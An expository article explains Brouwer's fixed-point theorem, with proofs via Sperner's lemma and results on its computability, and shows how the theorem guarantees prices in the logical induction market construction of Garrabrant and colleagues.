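# Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and its role in the logical induction construction

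## The theorem and the pricing problem it is used to solve

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map leaves where it is. Economists and game theorists have long used the theorem to show that markets and games have equilibria. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to a market whose goods are mathematical sentences, including ones nobody has yet proved or refuted. The paper shows how to set prices so that no trader with limited computing time makes unlimited profit at bounded risk.

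### Brouwer's theorem

The cube [0,1]^k is the set of all lists of k numbers, each from 0 to 1. It is a line segment when k = 1, a square when k = 2, and a k-dimensional cube when k is larger. A map f from the cube to itself is continuous if small enough changes in x make only small changes in f(x). By Brouwer's theorem, every such continuous map has a fixed point, which is a point x in the cube where f(x) = x.

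L. E. J. Brouwer proved the theorem at the end of a 1911 paper that also introduced the mapping degree, a basic tool of topology (Björner, Matoušek and Ziegler 2014, *Using Brouwer's fixed point theorem*). Other dates circulate because the paper is dated July 1910, which Hopf cites, while the journal volume is from 1912. Jacques Hadamard had published a proof in 1910. When people later asked Brouwer whether the theorem was correct, he answered "no". Van Dalen (2009), in *Brouwer's ε-fixed point from Sperner's lemma*, traces this answer to Brouwer's view that a point has not been shown to exist if there is no general way to approximate it.

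In one dimension, where f is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, the theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1, we have g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Because g is continuous, g(x) = 0 for some x in [0, 1], and at that point f(x) = x.

Dropping any of the hypotheses breaks the theorem.

- Continuity: send every x below 1/2 to 1, and every other x in the segment to 0. The map jumps over the diagonal, and no point stays put.
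- Closedness: on the segment without its endpoints, let f(x) = x/2. The only candidate for a fixed point is 0, which is missing.
- Convexity: rotate a circle by a quarter turn. A circle (the curve, without its inside) is closed and bounded, and every point on it moves.

The theorem holds for any region, convex or not, that can be deformed continuously and reversibly into a ball, so the versions for balls, cubes and triangles are interchangeable.

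### A finite search, then a limit

In more than one dimension, the intermediate value theorem is no longer enough. The most instructive replacement is Sperner's lemma, a fact about labelled triangles that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. Shapiro (2015) works through the two-dimensional case in *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem*.

Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle divided into small triangles that meet only at corners or along whole edges. Every corner of a small triangle is labelled 1, 2 or 3. The three corners of the big triangle have different labels, and any corner on a side of the big triangle has one of the two labels at the ends of that side. Corners in the interior may have any label. By the lemma, at least one small triangle then has all three labels.

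The proof works by counting doors, which are short edges with one end labelled 1 and the other labelled 2. On the outside of the big triangle, doors can lie only on the side from corner 1 to corner 2. The label switches an odd number of times along that side, so the number of outside doors is odd. Adding up the doors of all the small triangles counts each interior door twice and each outside door once, so the total is also odd. A small triangle has one door if it has all three labels, two if it has only the labels 1 and 2, and none otherwise. The number of small triangles with all three labels is therefore odd, so there is at least one.

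The doors also give a way to find a fully labelled triangle. We enter through an outside door and leave each two-door triangle by its other door, never using a door twice. The walk either stops in a fully labelled triangle or comes back outside. If it comes back outside, it has used two outside doors, and since the number of outside doors is odd, an unused one remains for us to enter through. There are finitely many triangles, so the search eventually stops in a fully labelled one.

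The map f enters through the labels. Describe each point of the triangle by three non-negative weights that add up to 1, with corner 1 at (1, 0, 0) and so on. If f moves a point, at least one weight must fall, because the new weights also add up to 1. Label the point with the number of a weight that falls. At corner 1 only the first weight can fall, and on the side between corners 1 and 2 the third weight is already zero and cannot, so the labels obey Sperner's rules. (If f happens to leave one of the labelled points where it was, the search is over.)

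For any tolerance ε, continuity on a closed bounded region gives a distance δ, which can be taken below ε/8, such that any two points closer than δ have images closer than ε/8. The small triangles can all be made narrower than δ. Sperner's lemma then gives one with corners p, q and r, where f lowers the first weight of p, the second of q and the third of r. Because q is within δ of p and f lowers the second weight of q, f can raise the second weight of p by less than ε/4. The same comparison with r shows that the third weight of p can also rise by less than ε/4. The first weight of p falls, so the total gain at p is less than ε/2. The weights sum to 1, so the losses equal the gains, and the weights of p change by less than ε in all. So p is an approximate fixed point, meaning a point that f moves by no more than the tolerance.

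Given δ, this first step is a finite search. The second step is a limit argument. For each n, take a point that f moves by at most 1/n. In a closed bounded region, some subsequence of these points converges to a point y of the region (the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem), and continuity gives f(y) = y. The argument does not show how to find the subsequence. Stopping at some finite n also does not guarantee that an exact fixed point is nearby. For example, the map f(x) = x + (1 − x)/1000 on the unit segment moves the point 0 by only 1/1000, but its only fixed point is 1.

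The step to exact fixed points depends on the real numbers, as Minagawa (2025) shows in *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma*. If the only numbers are fractions, Sperner's lemma still holds but Brouwer's theorem fails. Minagawa's counterexample sends fractions between 1 and √2 to 2, and those between √2 and 2 to 1. The map counts as continuous because it jumps only at √2, which is not a fraction. The first step fails here too, because no single δ works for the whole interval and every fraction moves by more than 0.4. Only the second step fails for the map f(x) = x/2 + 1/x, which sends fractions between 1 and 2 to fractions in the same range. It moves 17/12 by just 1/408, and other fractions by arbitrarily small amounts, but its only fixed point is √2. The difference matters in practice because prices in the market described below have to be fractions.

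The same two steps work in every dimension. Takeuchi and Suzuki (2011), in *An easily verifiable proof of the Brouwer fixed point theorem*, carry them out directly on the cube by labelling the points of a grid, using a parity argument, and then applying Bolzano–Weierstrass. Björner and colleagues use the board game Hex, in which a full board always has a winner. If f moved every point by at least ε, one could colour each grid point by a coordinate in which it moves that far. A winning path would then contain two neighbours that f moves at least ε in opposite directions, which is impossible on a fine grid because f is continuous.

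In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to maps F that send each point x of a closed, bounded, convex region to a non-empty convex set F(x) of points in that region. He proved that if the pairs (x, y) with y in F(x) form a closed set, then some x belongs to F(x). In the jumping example above, letting F(1/2) be the segment from 0 to 1 meets these conditions and makes 1/2 a fixed point.

### Prices for unproved sentences

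Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty about facts, such as how a coin lands, but has trouble with uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, arithmetic implies it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if φ is true, a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 and obeys the rules of probability must also be certain of φ, before computing a single digit. Real reasoners need a way to assign φ a probability before they have worked out whether it is true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a program that must judge how likely another program is to cooperate with it before it has a proof either way.

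The classical defence of the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is far too strict for logical facts, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can already make a Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits this objection to the philosopher Eells and responds by limiting the bookmaker. The reasoner's probabilities only have to withstand betting schemes that a reasonably fast program could produce. Stating this exactly takes several definitions, all from *Logical Induction*.

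A *price* is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a sentence. It is both the reasoner's probability for the sentence and the cost of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Pₙ(φ) denotes the price of φ on day n. A *market* is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, … of daily price lists in which every price is a rational number.

Proved sentences come from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that outputs a growing finite list Dₙ of them. The standard example outputs on day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

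A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It need not be consistent, since finding a contradiction can take years. The worlds not yet ruled out on day n are those that respect the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in Dₙ true. A false equation can hold in one of these worlds until the deductive process refutes it.

A *trading strategy* for day n is a rule for buying and selling shares that day. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, and the order is to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ. The purchase costs 1.20 dollars, the sale brings in 60 cents, and the full record of the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. The −0.6 is the cash term. Put the current prices in for φ and ψ and the total is exactly zero, as it is for every trade at market prices. In general a strategy has the form

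Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where ξᵢ is the number of shares of φᵢ to buy (negative for a sale). These quantities are functions of all the prices up to and including today's, and they must be continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues build them from prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a form of division that cannot blow up. One such strategy compares φ with its double negation, which is true exactly when φ is, and buys the cheaper while selling the dearer, in proportion to the gap between them.

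A trade therefore gains or loses money only in a world where the shares' value differs from the day's prices. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of 2.47 dollars. In worlds where 1 + 1 = 2, the trader gains 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1.53 dollars if it is false. In worlds where 1 + 1 ≠ 2, the trader loses 6.47 dollars if the conjecture is true and 5.47 dollars if it is false. These losses count against the trader until the deductive process outputs "1 + 1 = 2".

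A *trader* is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out Tₙ in time polynomial in n. The trader *exploits* the market if the values of its accumulated holdings, across every day n and every world not yet ruled out on that day, are bounded below but not above.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears in the published list on day t, the trader's possible loss never exceeds t/2 dollars, and from then on its guaranteed profit grows by 50 cents a day without end, so the trader exploits the market. Buying a share a day of a sentence that the deductive process never settles is not exploitation, because the possible losses grow along with the possible gains. But a trader can exploit the market even if the sentences it buys are never decided. Let φ and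 ψ be two sentences of which at least one must be true, with neither provable alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once "φ or ψ" has been published, they are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. If the market keeps offering those prices, a trader can exploit it by buying both repeatedly.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a *logical inductor*. The criterion allows a trader to make a finite profit and the market to misprice any sentence for any finite time, but it constrains prices in the long run. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the prices of a logical inductor have to converge. If no fast method predicts the distant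 digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents as n grows.

### Prices that depend on trades that depend on prices

The remaining problem is to find such prices, which is difficult because each day's trades and prices depend on each other. By definition, a trading strategy's rule for day n uses the prices of day n, and those prices have to be chosen in view of the trades they will cause.

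For some trading rules, no price stops the trading. A language that can describe computations can describe the program that sets the prices, so it contains a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys χ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the trader profits by buying, and if the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader profits by selling. The trader's rule has the same jump at 1/2 as the discontinuous map that had no fixed point.

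Garrabrant and colleagues rule this trader out by requiring continuity, which they interpret as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices. With one sentence on sale, the intermediate value theorem implies that a continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 does neither at some price in between. With k sentences on sale, changing the price of one can alter the demand for all the others, so adjusting the prices one at a time may never finish. The prices must therefore be found together, as a fixed point in [0,1]^k of a map that adjusts each sentence's price according to the demand for it.

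## Setting prices that no trader can exploit

### The Fixed Point Lemma

On a given day, the earlier prices are already settled, so the orders of a trading strategy T depend only on that day's price list V. T(V)[φ] is the number of shares of φ that T buys at prices V, and it is negative when T sells. T trades only finitely many sentences, say k, and every other sentence can have price 0, so V is a point in the cube [0,1]^k. The Fixed Point Lemma of Garrabrant and colleagues states that for some V in this cube, T's trade that day makes no profit in any world.

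The proof uses a map that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

If φ costs 40 cents and the trader buys 0.3 shares, the new price is 70 cents. If it buys two shares, the minimum reduces the sum from 2.4 to 1. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but this doesn't affect the proof, which only uses points that the adjustment leaves unchanged. The map sends the cube to itself because the maximum and minimum keep every price between 0 and 1, and it is continuous because T is. So by Brouwer's theorem, fix(V) = V for some V.

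At such a V, each sentence falls under one of three cases.

- If V(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1, the maximum and minimum have no effect, so V(φ) = V(φ) + T(V)[φ] and the trader does not trade φ.
- If V(φ) = 1, the trader may buy φ but not sell it, because a sale would lower the price.
- If V(φ) = 0, the trader may sell φ but not buy it, because a purchase would raise the price.

So the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. Neither trade can make a profit, because a share never pays more than $1 or less than $0. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's gain in W is the sum of the terms T(V)[φ]·(W(φ) − V(φ)), and at the fixed point every term is zero or negative. This holds in all worlds, including inconsistent ones, so the argument doesn't depend on which sentences are theorems.

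What the trader buys depends on the prices, so we can't skip Brouwer's theorem by setting the price at $1 for whatever the trader buys and $0 for whatever it sells. IssaRice considers this shortcut in *Logical inductor construction*, a set of study notes on the proof, and finds it circular.

Research on forecasting had already produced results of this kind. In the game studied in *Defensive forecasting*, a sceptic announces a continuous rule S(p) for how much to bet on an event at each probability p, and a forecaster then names p. The forecaster picks a p where S(p) = 0 if one exists. Otherwise S always has the same sign, and the forecaster names 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. The sceptic gains nothing in either case. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the result to events with many outcomes. Its proof relies on the Schauder–Tikhonov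 theorem, a relative of Brouwer's theorem that also covers infinitely many dimensions. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) credits the basic idea to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin.

### An example with two sentences

Suppose a trader deals in two sentences, φ and ψ. At prices V it buys V(ψ) − V(φ) shares of φ and 1 − V(φ) − V(ψ) shares of ψ. If φ costs a and ψ costs b, adding the orders to the prices gives

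fix(a, b) = (a + b − a, b + 1 − a − b) = (b, 1 − a).

Both results already lie between 0 and 1, so the maximum and minimum don't change them. The map rotates the square a quarter turn about its centre. A fixed point must satisfy a = b and b = 1 − a, so the only one is (0.5, 0.5), where the trader places no orders.

Applying the map repeatedly is the natural way to look for this point, but it can fail. From (0.9, 0.1), the prices go to (0.1, 0.1), then (0.1, 0.9), then (0.9, 0.9), then back to (0.9, 0.1), and the cycle repeats forever. Stopping at any of these four pairs would offer the trader a possible gain of $0.72. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, the trader sells 0.8 shares of φ for $0.72 and doesn't trade ψ. It keeps the whole $0.72 if φ is false and loses $0.08 if φ is true.

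IssaRice notices that moving a price up or down by a fixed amount can make it go back and forth endlessly, and suggests making the step proportional to the size of the order, which leads to the map fix. The quarter turn shows that this is not enough with two sentences. Moving only halfway at each step would work in this case, because the prices would spiral in to the centre. But if a trader buys V(ψ) − 0.5 shares of φ and 0.5 − V(φ) shares of ψ, its orders always point at right angles to the line from the centre to the current prices. From any point inside the square other than the centre, even a tiny step in that direction ends slightly further from the centre. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for this trader too, but following the trader's orders does not lead there.

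### Why the trades must be continuous

Suppose that a trader buys one share of φ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. For this trader, fix is the jumping map from the first section, which has no fixed point. When the trader buys, it gains more than 50 cents if φ is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 50 cents if φ is false. So at every price there is a world in which it gains at least 50 cents.

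Garrabrant and colleagues replace a test that jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as x exceeds y with a ramp, a function that is 0 up to y, rises in a straight line to 1 at y + δ, and stays at 1 from there on. The width δ can be any positive fraction. With a width of one cent, the trader above buys a full share at 49 cents or less, half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50 cents. It sells half a share at 50.5 cents and a full share at 51 cents or more. The map fix now has a fixed point at 50 cents, where the trader does nothing.

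The proof that a logical inductor's prices converge shows how the ramp reduces a trader's profit. If the price of φ keeps swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader with sharp thresholds earns more than 20 cents each time. The continuous trader in the proof begins to buy below 45 cents and holds a full share once the price is below 40. It begins to sell above 55 cents and has sold everything once the price is above 60. Since it may do most of its buying just below 45 cents and most of its selling just above 55, its guaranteed profit is only 10 cents each time. This is still exploitation, because the profits accumulate without end while the possible losses stay bounded, as the trader never holds more than one share. A continuous trader can therefore still profit from a mistake of any definite size. But it cannot bet its full stake on which side of an exact threshold the price lies,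 as it would need to do to profit from the sentence χ that refers to its own price.

An alternative is to allow the jumps and choose prices at random. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, consider weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for other forecasts. No forecaster who names a single number each day can be calibrated in this weather. Foster and Hart give two remedies. The first is to score nearby forecasts together, with weights that vary continuously, so that a fixed-point theorem guarantees a suitable forecast. The second is to keep the strict score and draw the forecast at random, with probabilities supplied by von Neumann's minimax theorem. This only requires solving a linear program, which is much easier than finding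 a fixed point.

Randomising also works against the jumping trader, as long as the truth of φ does not depend on the random draw. If a fair coin sets the price at 49 or 50 cents, the trader buys at 49 and sells at 50. If φ is true, it gains 51 cents on the purchase or loses 50 on the sale. If φ is false, it loses 49 cents on the purchase or gains 50 on the sale. Its average gain is half a cent in both cases, and closer prices make it smaller. Vovk proves in general that the random forecasts can all lie within an arbitrarily small distance of one another. The proof smooths the bettor's jumps into a continuous rule and applies the continuous theorem to it.

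Random prices fail if the outcome can react to the number drawn. Foster and Hart's guarantee holds for single-number forecasts even when the weather depends on the forecast, but not for random ones. This is a reason to use continuous trading strategies in logical induction, where χ depends on the actual price. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention that a strategy could offer a set of acceptable trades, in which case Kakutani's theorem would replace Brouwer's. At 50 cents, for example, the jumping trader could accept anything from selling one share to buying one, including no trade.

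### From one trader to all of them

Garrabrant and colleagues call the procedure that sets prices against a known strategy *MarketMaker*. Prices have to be fractions, but the exact fixed point may not be, so on day n MarketMaker searches for fractions at which the trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher 2017) describes these as prices at which the trader buys only above 1 − 2^(−n) and sells only below 2^(−n). This is slightly inaccurate, because the condition limits the gain from the whole trade. A tiny purchase at 50 cents satisfies it, while buying a hundred shares at exactly 1 − 2^(−n) would violate it.

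The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than a dollar over any number of days. A trader that faces MarketMaker every day can therefore never be a full dollar ahead, so it cannot exploit the market.

The logical induction criterion, however, requires one sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Running MarketMaker against the sum of all their trades does not guarantee this, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains. Every efficiently computable trader has a counterpart that makes exactly the opposite trades, and if the sum gives the two equal weight, their trades cancel. One of them could then make unlimited profits at the other's expense without affecting the sum.

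*Budgeter* solves this by capping each trader's losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number, and applies two rules on each day. The first looks at the trader's past. If on some earlier day its holdings were worth −b dollars or less in a world not yet ruled out on that day, it makes no further trades. Otherwise the second rule shrinks today's trade where necessary. For a world W, let L(W) be the loss that today's trade would make in W, and let G(W) be the value in W of everything the trader already holds. Budgeter multiplies the trade by the smallest value of

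1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + G(W)))

over the worlds not yet ruled out. Here b + G(W) is the money the trader has left in W. IssaRice gives the example of someone with $10 who is about to lose $30 according to one person and $50 according to another. Multiplying the trade by 10/50 reduces the losses to $6 and $10, so the money suffices either way.

Such a reduction happens at most once. The first rule uses the trader's unreduced trades, and the trade that needed reducing brings their total value below −b, so trading stops the next day.

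The loss L(W) depends on today's prices, so the factor does too. Budgeter computes the factor with the operations that trading strategies allow, so the reduced trade is still a continuous strategy. A simpler rule that cancelled any trade over budget would reintroduce a discontinuity, and Brouwer's theorem would no longer apply.

Budgeter does not change a trader whose worth always stays above −b. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so for some b the budgeted copy makes the same trades and exploits the market too.

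The *TradingFirm* procedure combines all the budgeted traders into one. It works from a list of the efficiently computable traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so each entry in the list pairs a program with a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm evaluates the polynomial at n and runs the program for at most that many steps. If the program outputs a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that entry makes no trade. Every entry is efficiently computable, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once.

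Let Bₙ(b, k) be the trade that the kth trader on the list makes on day n under a budget of b dollars. TradingFirm's own trade is

Fₙ = the sum of 2^(−k−b) · Bₙ(b, k) over all k = 1, 2, 3, … and all b = 1, 2, 3, ….

This infinite sum reduces to a finite formula. The kth trader only starts on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. For each of them, TradingFirm can compute a budget large enough that it could not have limited any trade so far, whatever the prices. All copies of that trader with larger budgets make identical trades, so a single term with their combined weight can replace them. Starting late changes a trader's worth by at most a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect whether the trader exploits the market.

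A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars and has weight 2^(−k−b), so it costs TradingFirm at most b · 2^(−k−b) dollars. For a given k, these losses add up over all budgets to at most 2^(−k) · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2 · 2^(−k) dollars. The numbers 2^(−k) add up to 1, so TradingFirm never loses more than $2 in any world not yet ruled out.

Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. One of its budgeted copies does too, and TradingFirm receives a fixed fraction 2^(−k−b) of that copy's gains. The other copies can subtract at most $2. TradingFirm's possible gains therefore grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market too.

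### The daily recursion

The full algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA, runs TradingFirm and MarketMaker against each other. On day n, TradingFirm takes the prices of all earlier days (none on the first day) and produces the strategy Fₙ, a formula in which day n's prices are still unknown. MarketMaker then finds prices for that formula, and LIA adds these prices to the history.

Theorem 5.4.2 of *Logical Induction* states that the resulting prices form a logical inductor. If an efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, TradingFirm would exploit them too. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices against TradingFirm, which keeps TradingFirm's net gain below one dollar, so TradingFirm does not exploit them. Therefore no efficiently computable trader does either. TradingFirm does not need to run in polynomial time, because MarketMaker's guarantee holds against any computable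 sequence of strategies.

The same bounds limit how long a mistake can last. Suppose the trader from the first section that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day is third on the list, and the deductive process publishes that sentence on day 10. The trader starts on day 3, so it buys seven shares before publication and risks at most $7. A budget of $8 therefore never restricts it, and the copy with that budget has weight 2^(−11), or 1/2048. TradingFirm's worth stays below $1 and the other copies lose at most $2 between them, so this copy's weighted worth must stay below $3, and its worth before weighting below 3 × 2048 = 6,144 dollars. If the price stayed at 50 cents, then from day 10 on every share would be worth 50 cents more than it cost, and the copy would reach that limit with its 12,288th share. In general, the sum of the daily gaps between the price and $1 must be finite, so the price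 tends to $1.

The deductive process affects prices only through the budgets. MarketMaker's condition covers all worlds, including those the process has ruled out. Once the process has published "1 + 1 = 2", anyone who keeps selling it below $1 loses money in every remaining world and eventually uses up any fixed budget.

The construction uses Brouwer's theorem only in the Fixed Point Lemma, where it guarantees that the prices MarketMaker searches for exist. Budgeter, the list of traders, the weighted sum and the final contradiction use only arithmetic and checks on finitely many cases.

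For continuous strategies in general, the lemma is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem. Foster and Hart prove a version for any closed, bounded, convex region and note the equivalence. On the cube, Brouwer's theorem follows from the lemma by a short argument. Given a continuous map f from the cube to itself, let a trader buy f(V)(φ) − V(φ) shares of each sentence φ at prices V. (The trader in the quarter-turn example has this form.) By the lemma, there are prices V at which the trader's gain, the sum of the terms (f(V)(φ) − V(φ))·(W(φ) − V(φ)), is at most zero in every world W. Since f(V) is a weighted average of the corners of the cube, where all the values are 0 or 1, the sum is still at most zero with f(V) in place of W. It is then a sum of squares, so every square is zero and f(V) = V.

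LIA needs only an approximate fixed point, because MarketMaker may leave the trader a gain of 2^(−n). Suppose fix moves every price by at most ε. Then the trader buys at most ε shares of a sentence unless its price is within ε of $1, and sells at most ε shares unless the price is within ε of $0. Its gain on each sentence is at most ε or ε times the number of shares it trades, whichever is larger. A small enough ε therefore keeps the total gain within 2^(−n), and the finite argument from Sperner's lemma provides an approximate fixed point for that ε.

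## Computing the prices, and what it costs

### A search that has to end

MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. On day n, it scans the trading strategy's formula to find the k sentences that the strategy trades. It then goes through the lists of k fractions from 0 to 1, for example in order of increasing denominator. For each list, it computes the most the trade could gain in any world, and it stops at the first list where this is at most 2^(−n) dollars.

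Each test takes finitely many steps. There are infinitely many worlds, but the trade's value depends only on which of the k sentences are true, which leaves 2^k cases. In each case the gain is a fraction that MarketMaker can compute exactly, because the operations in a trading strategy turn fractions into fractions. They allow division only of 1 by a number that is at least 1. MarketMaker can also avoid checking all 2^k cases. The condition covers inconsistent worlds too, so each sentence can be true or false independently of the others, and the largest possible gain is the sum of the largest gains on the individual sentences. Testing a list is therefore fast, and the long running time comes from the number of lists.

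The search ends because, by the Fixed Point Lemma, there is an exact point V where the trade gains nothing in any world. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the largest gain over the 2^k cases is a continuous function of the prices, so it stays below 2^(−n) close enough to V. Some list of fractions lies that close, and the search either reaches it or stops earlier at another acceptable list. Brouwer's theorem therefore guarantees that the program halts, although the program never computes V.

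Suppose a trader deals in a single sentence φ and buys 1/2 − V² shares when the price is V. The only price at which it doesn't trade is 1/√2, about 0.7071, which is irrational. At a price of 0.7 it buys 0.01 shares and gains $0.003 if φ is true. This gain is within the limit on day 8 (about $0.0039) but not on day 9 (about $0.00195). A search that tries fractions in order of increasing denominator would stop at 7/10 on day 8 and at 12/17 on day 9, where the possible gain is about $0.0005. With a limit of zero the search would never end, because this trader can gain something at every rational price.

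### Computable maps without computable fixed points

A real number is computable if some program approximates it to any requested accuracy. For example, 1/√2 is computable even though it is irrational. The question is then whether every computable map covered by Brouwer's theorem has a computable fixed point.

In one dimension this is true. Let g(x) = f(x) − x, and suppose neither 0 nor 1 is a fixed point, so g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If g is zero throughout some interval, any fraction in that interval is a computable fixed point. Otherwise every interval contains fractions where g is not zero. A program can find one near the middle, determine the sign of g there, keep the part of the interval across which the sign changes, and repeat. Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, credits the underlying result to Alan Turing and Ernst Specker. He adds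 that no single program can take a program for each such function and compute a zero of that function. The argument above has the same limitation, since it gives no way to tell which of the two cases holds.

In two dimensions, a computable map may have no computable fixed point. V. P. Orevkov in 1963 and G. Baigger in 1985 constructed computable maps of the square that move every point whose coordinates are both computable. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, explains both constructions and relates them to *weak Kőnig's lemma*, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. A path starts at the root and turns left or right at each step. In 1952 Stephen Kleene found an infinite tree that a program can describe completely, although no program can trace an infinite path through it.

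The binary digits of a number from 0 to 1 describe a path, where each 0 is a left turn and each 1 is a right turn. A program can trace the path of a computable number, so that path must leave Kleene's tree after finitely many steps. The numbers whose paths leave the tree at the same place form an interval. Together these intervals cover every computable number from 0 to 1, but they miss the numbers whose digits follow an infinite path through the tree. Pairing the intervals gives rectangles that cover every computable point of the square without covering the whole square.

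Orevkov's map pushes every computable point out to the edge of the square, leaves points already on the edge where they are, and then rotates the edge by a quarter turn. The map has no fixed point, because every image lies on the edge and the rotation moves every edge point. Brouwer's theorem rules out such a continuous map on the whole square, but Orevkov constructs one on the computable points by adding one rectangle at a time. Each new rectangle has a free side, which touches neither an earlier rectangle nor the edge of the square, and he pushes the rectangle's points away from that side to places where the map already has values. To compute the image of a point, a program approximates the point until it can confirm that the point lies inside the rectangles added so far. The map does not extend continuously to the rest of the square, so it does not contradict Brouwer's theorem.

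Baigger's map is continuous on the whole square. It moves points towards a target, the first point on the diagonal that the rectangles found so far do not cover. As the program finds more rectangles, the target moves along the diagonal and approaches a point (v, v), where v is not computable. Each stage moves only the points that lie at least a certain margin inside the rectangles. The margin shrinks from stage to stage, and later stages leave the map unchanged further in. Every computable point eventually lies far enough inside to move, while (v, v) stays fixed. The construction needs two dimensions because the direction of motion has to turn towards each new target. The displacement can turn in the plane without becoming zero, but on a line it can only reverse by passing through zero, which would create a fixed point.

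*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) shows that in dimensions two and above, finding a fixed point is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path in an infinite binary tree. A program that can obtain one solution to either problem can compute a solution to the other.

To get from paths to fixed points, cut the square into quarters, cut those into quarters, and so on, and discard a piece once a calculation shows that f moves every point in it. The remaining pieces form an infinite tree, because f has a fixed point, and an infinite path through the tree closes in on one. The opposite direction starts from a tree whose infinite paths correspond to a closed set A of numbers. Brattka and colleagues know how to build a map whose fixed points are exactly a given connected set, but A usually consists of scattered points. In three dimensions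 they therefore use the points (x, y, z) of the cube for which

- x is in A and z = 0, or
- x and y are both in A, or
- y is in A and z = 1.

This set is connected, and any point in it yields a member of A. If z is less than 1, then x is in A, and if z is greater than 0, then y is in A. A program can always confirm at least one of these inequalities. The construction in two dimensions is more complicated.

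At least one fixed point of a computable map is always limit-computable, which means that a program's successive outputs approach it, although there may be no computable bound on how close they are at any stage. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which supplied the last step in the proof of Brouwer's theorem, does not guarantee limit-computable limits. Brattka cites a 2008 result of Le Roux and Ziegler that some computable sequences of numbers from 0 to 1 have no subsequence with a limit-computable limit. The usual proof of Brouwer's theorem therefore relies on a stronger principle than the theorem needs.

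### Why MarketMaker escapes

MarketMaker avoids these obstacles because it only needs approximate fixed points, which a finite search can find. Even the exact prices are probably computable, though this is an inference from the definition of trading strategies, not a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. Once the earlier prices are fixed, the equation fix(V) = V, where fix is the map that adds the trader's orders to the prices, becomes a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. For example, m is the larger of a and b exactly when m ≥ a, m ≥ b and (m − a)(m − b) = 0. A reciprocal r = 1/m adds the equation r·m = 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the system has a real solution. By Alfred Tarski's theorem on quantifier elimination, it must then have a solution in algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. All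 algebraic numbers, including 1/√2, are computable.

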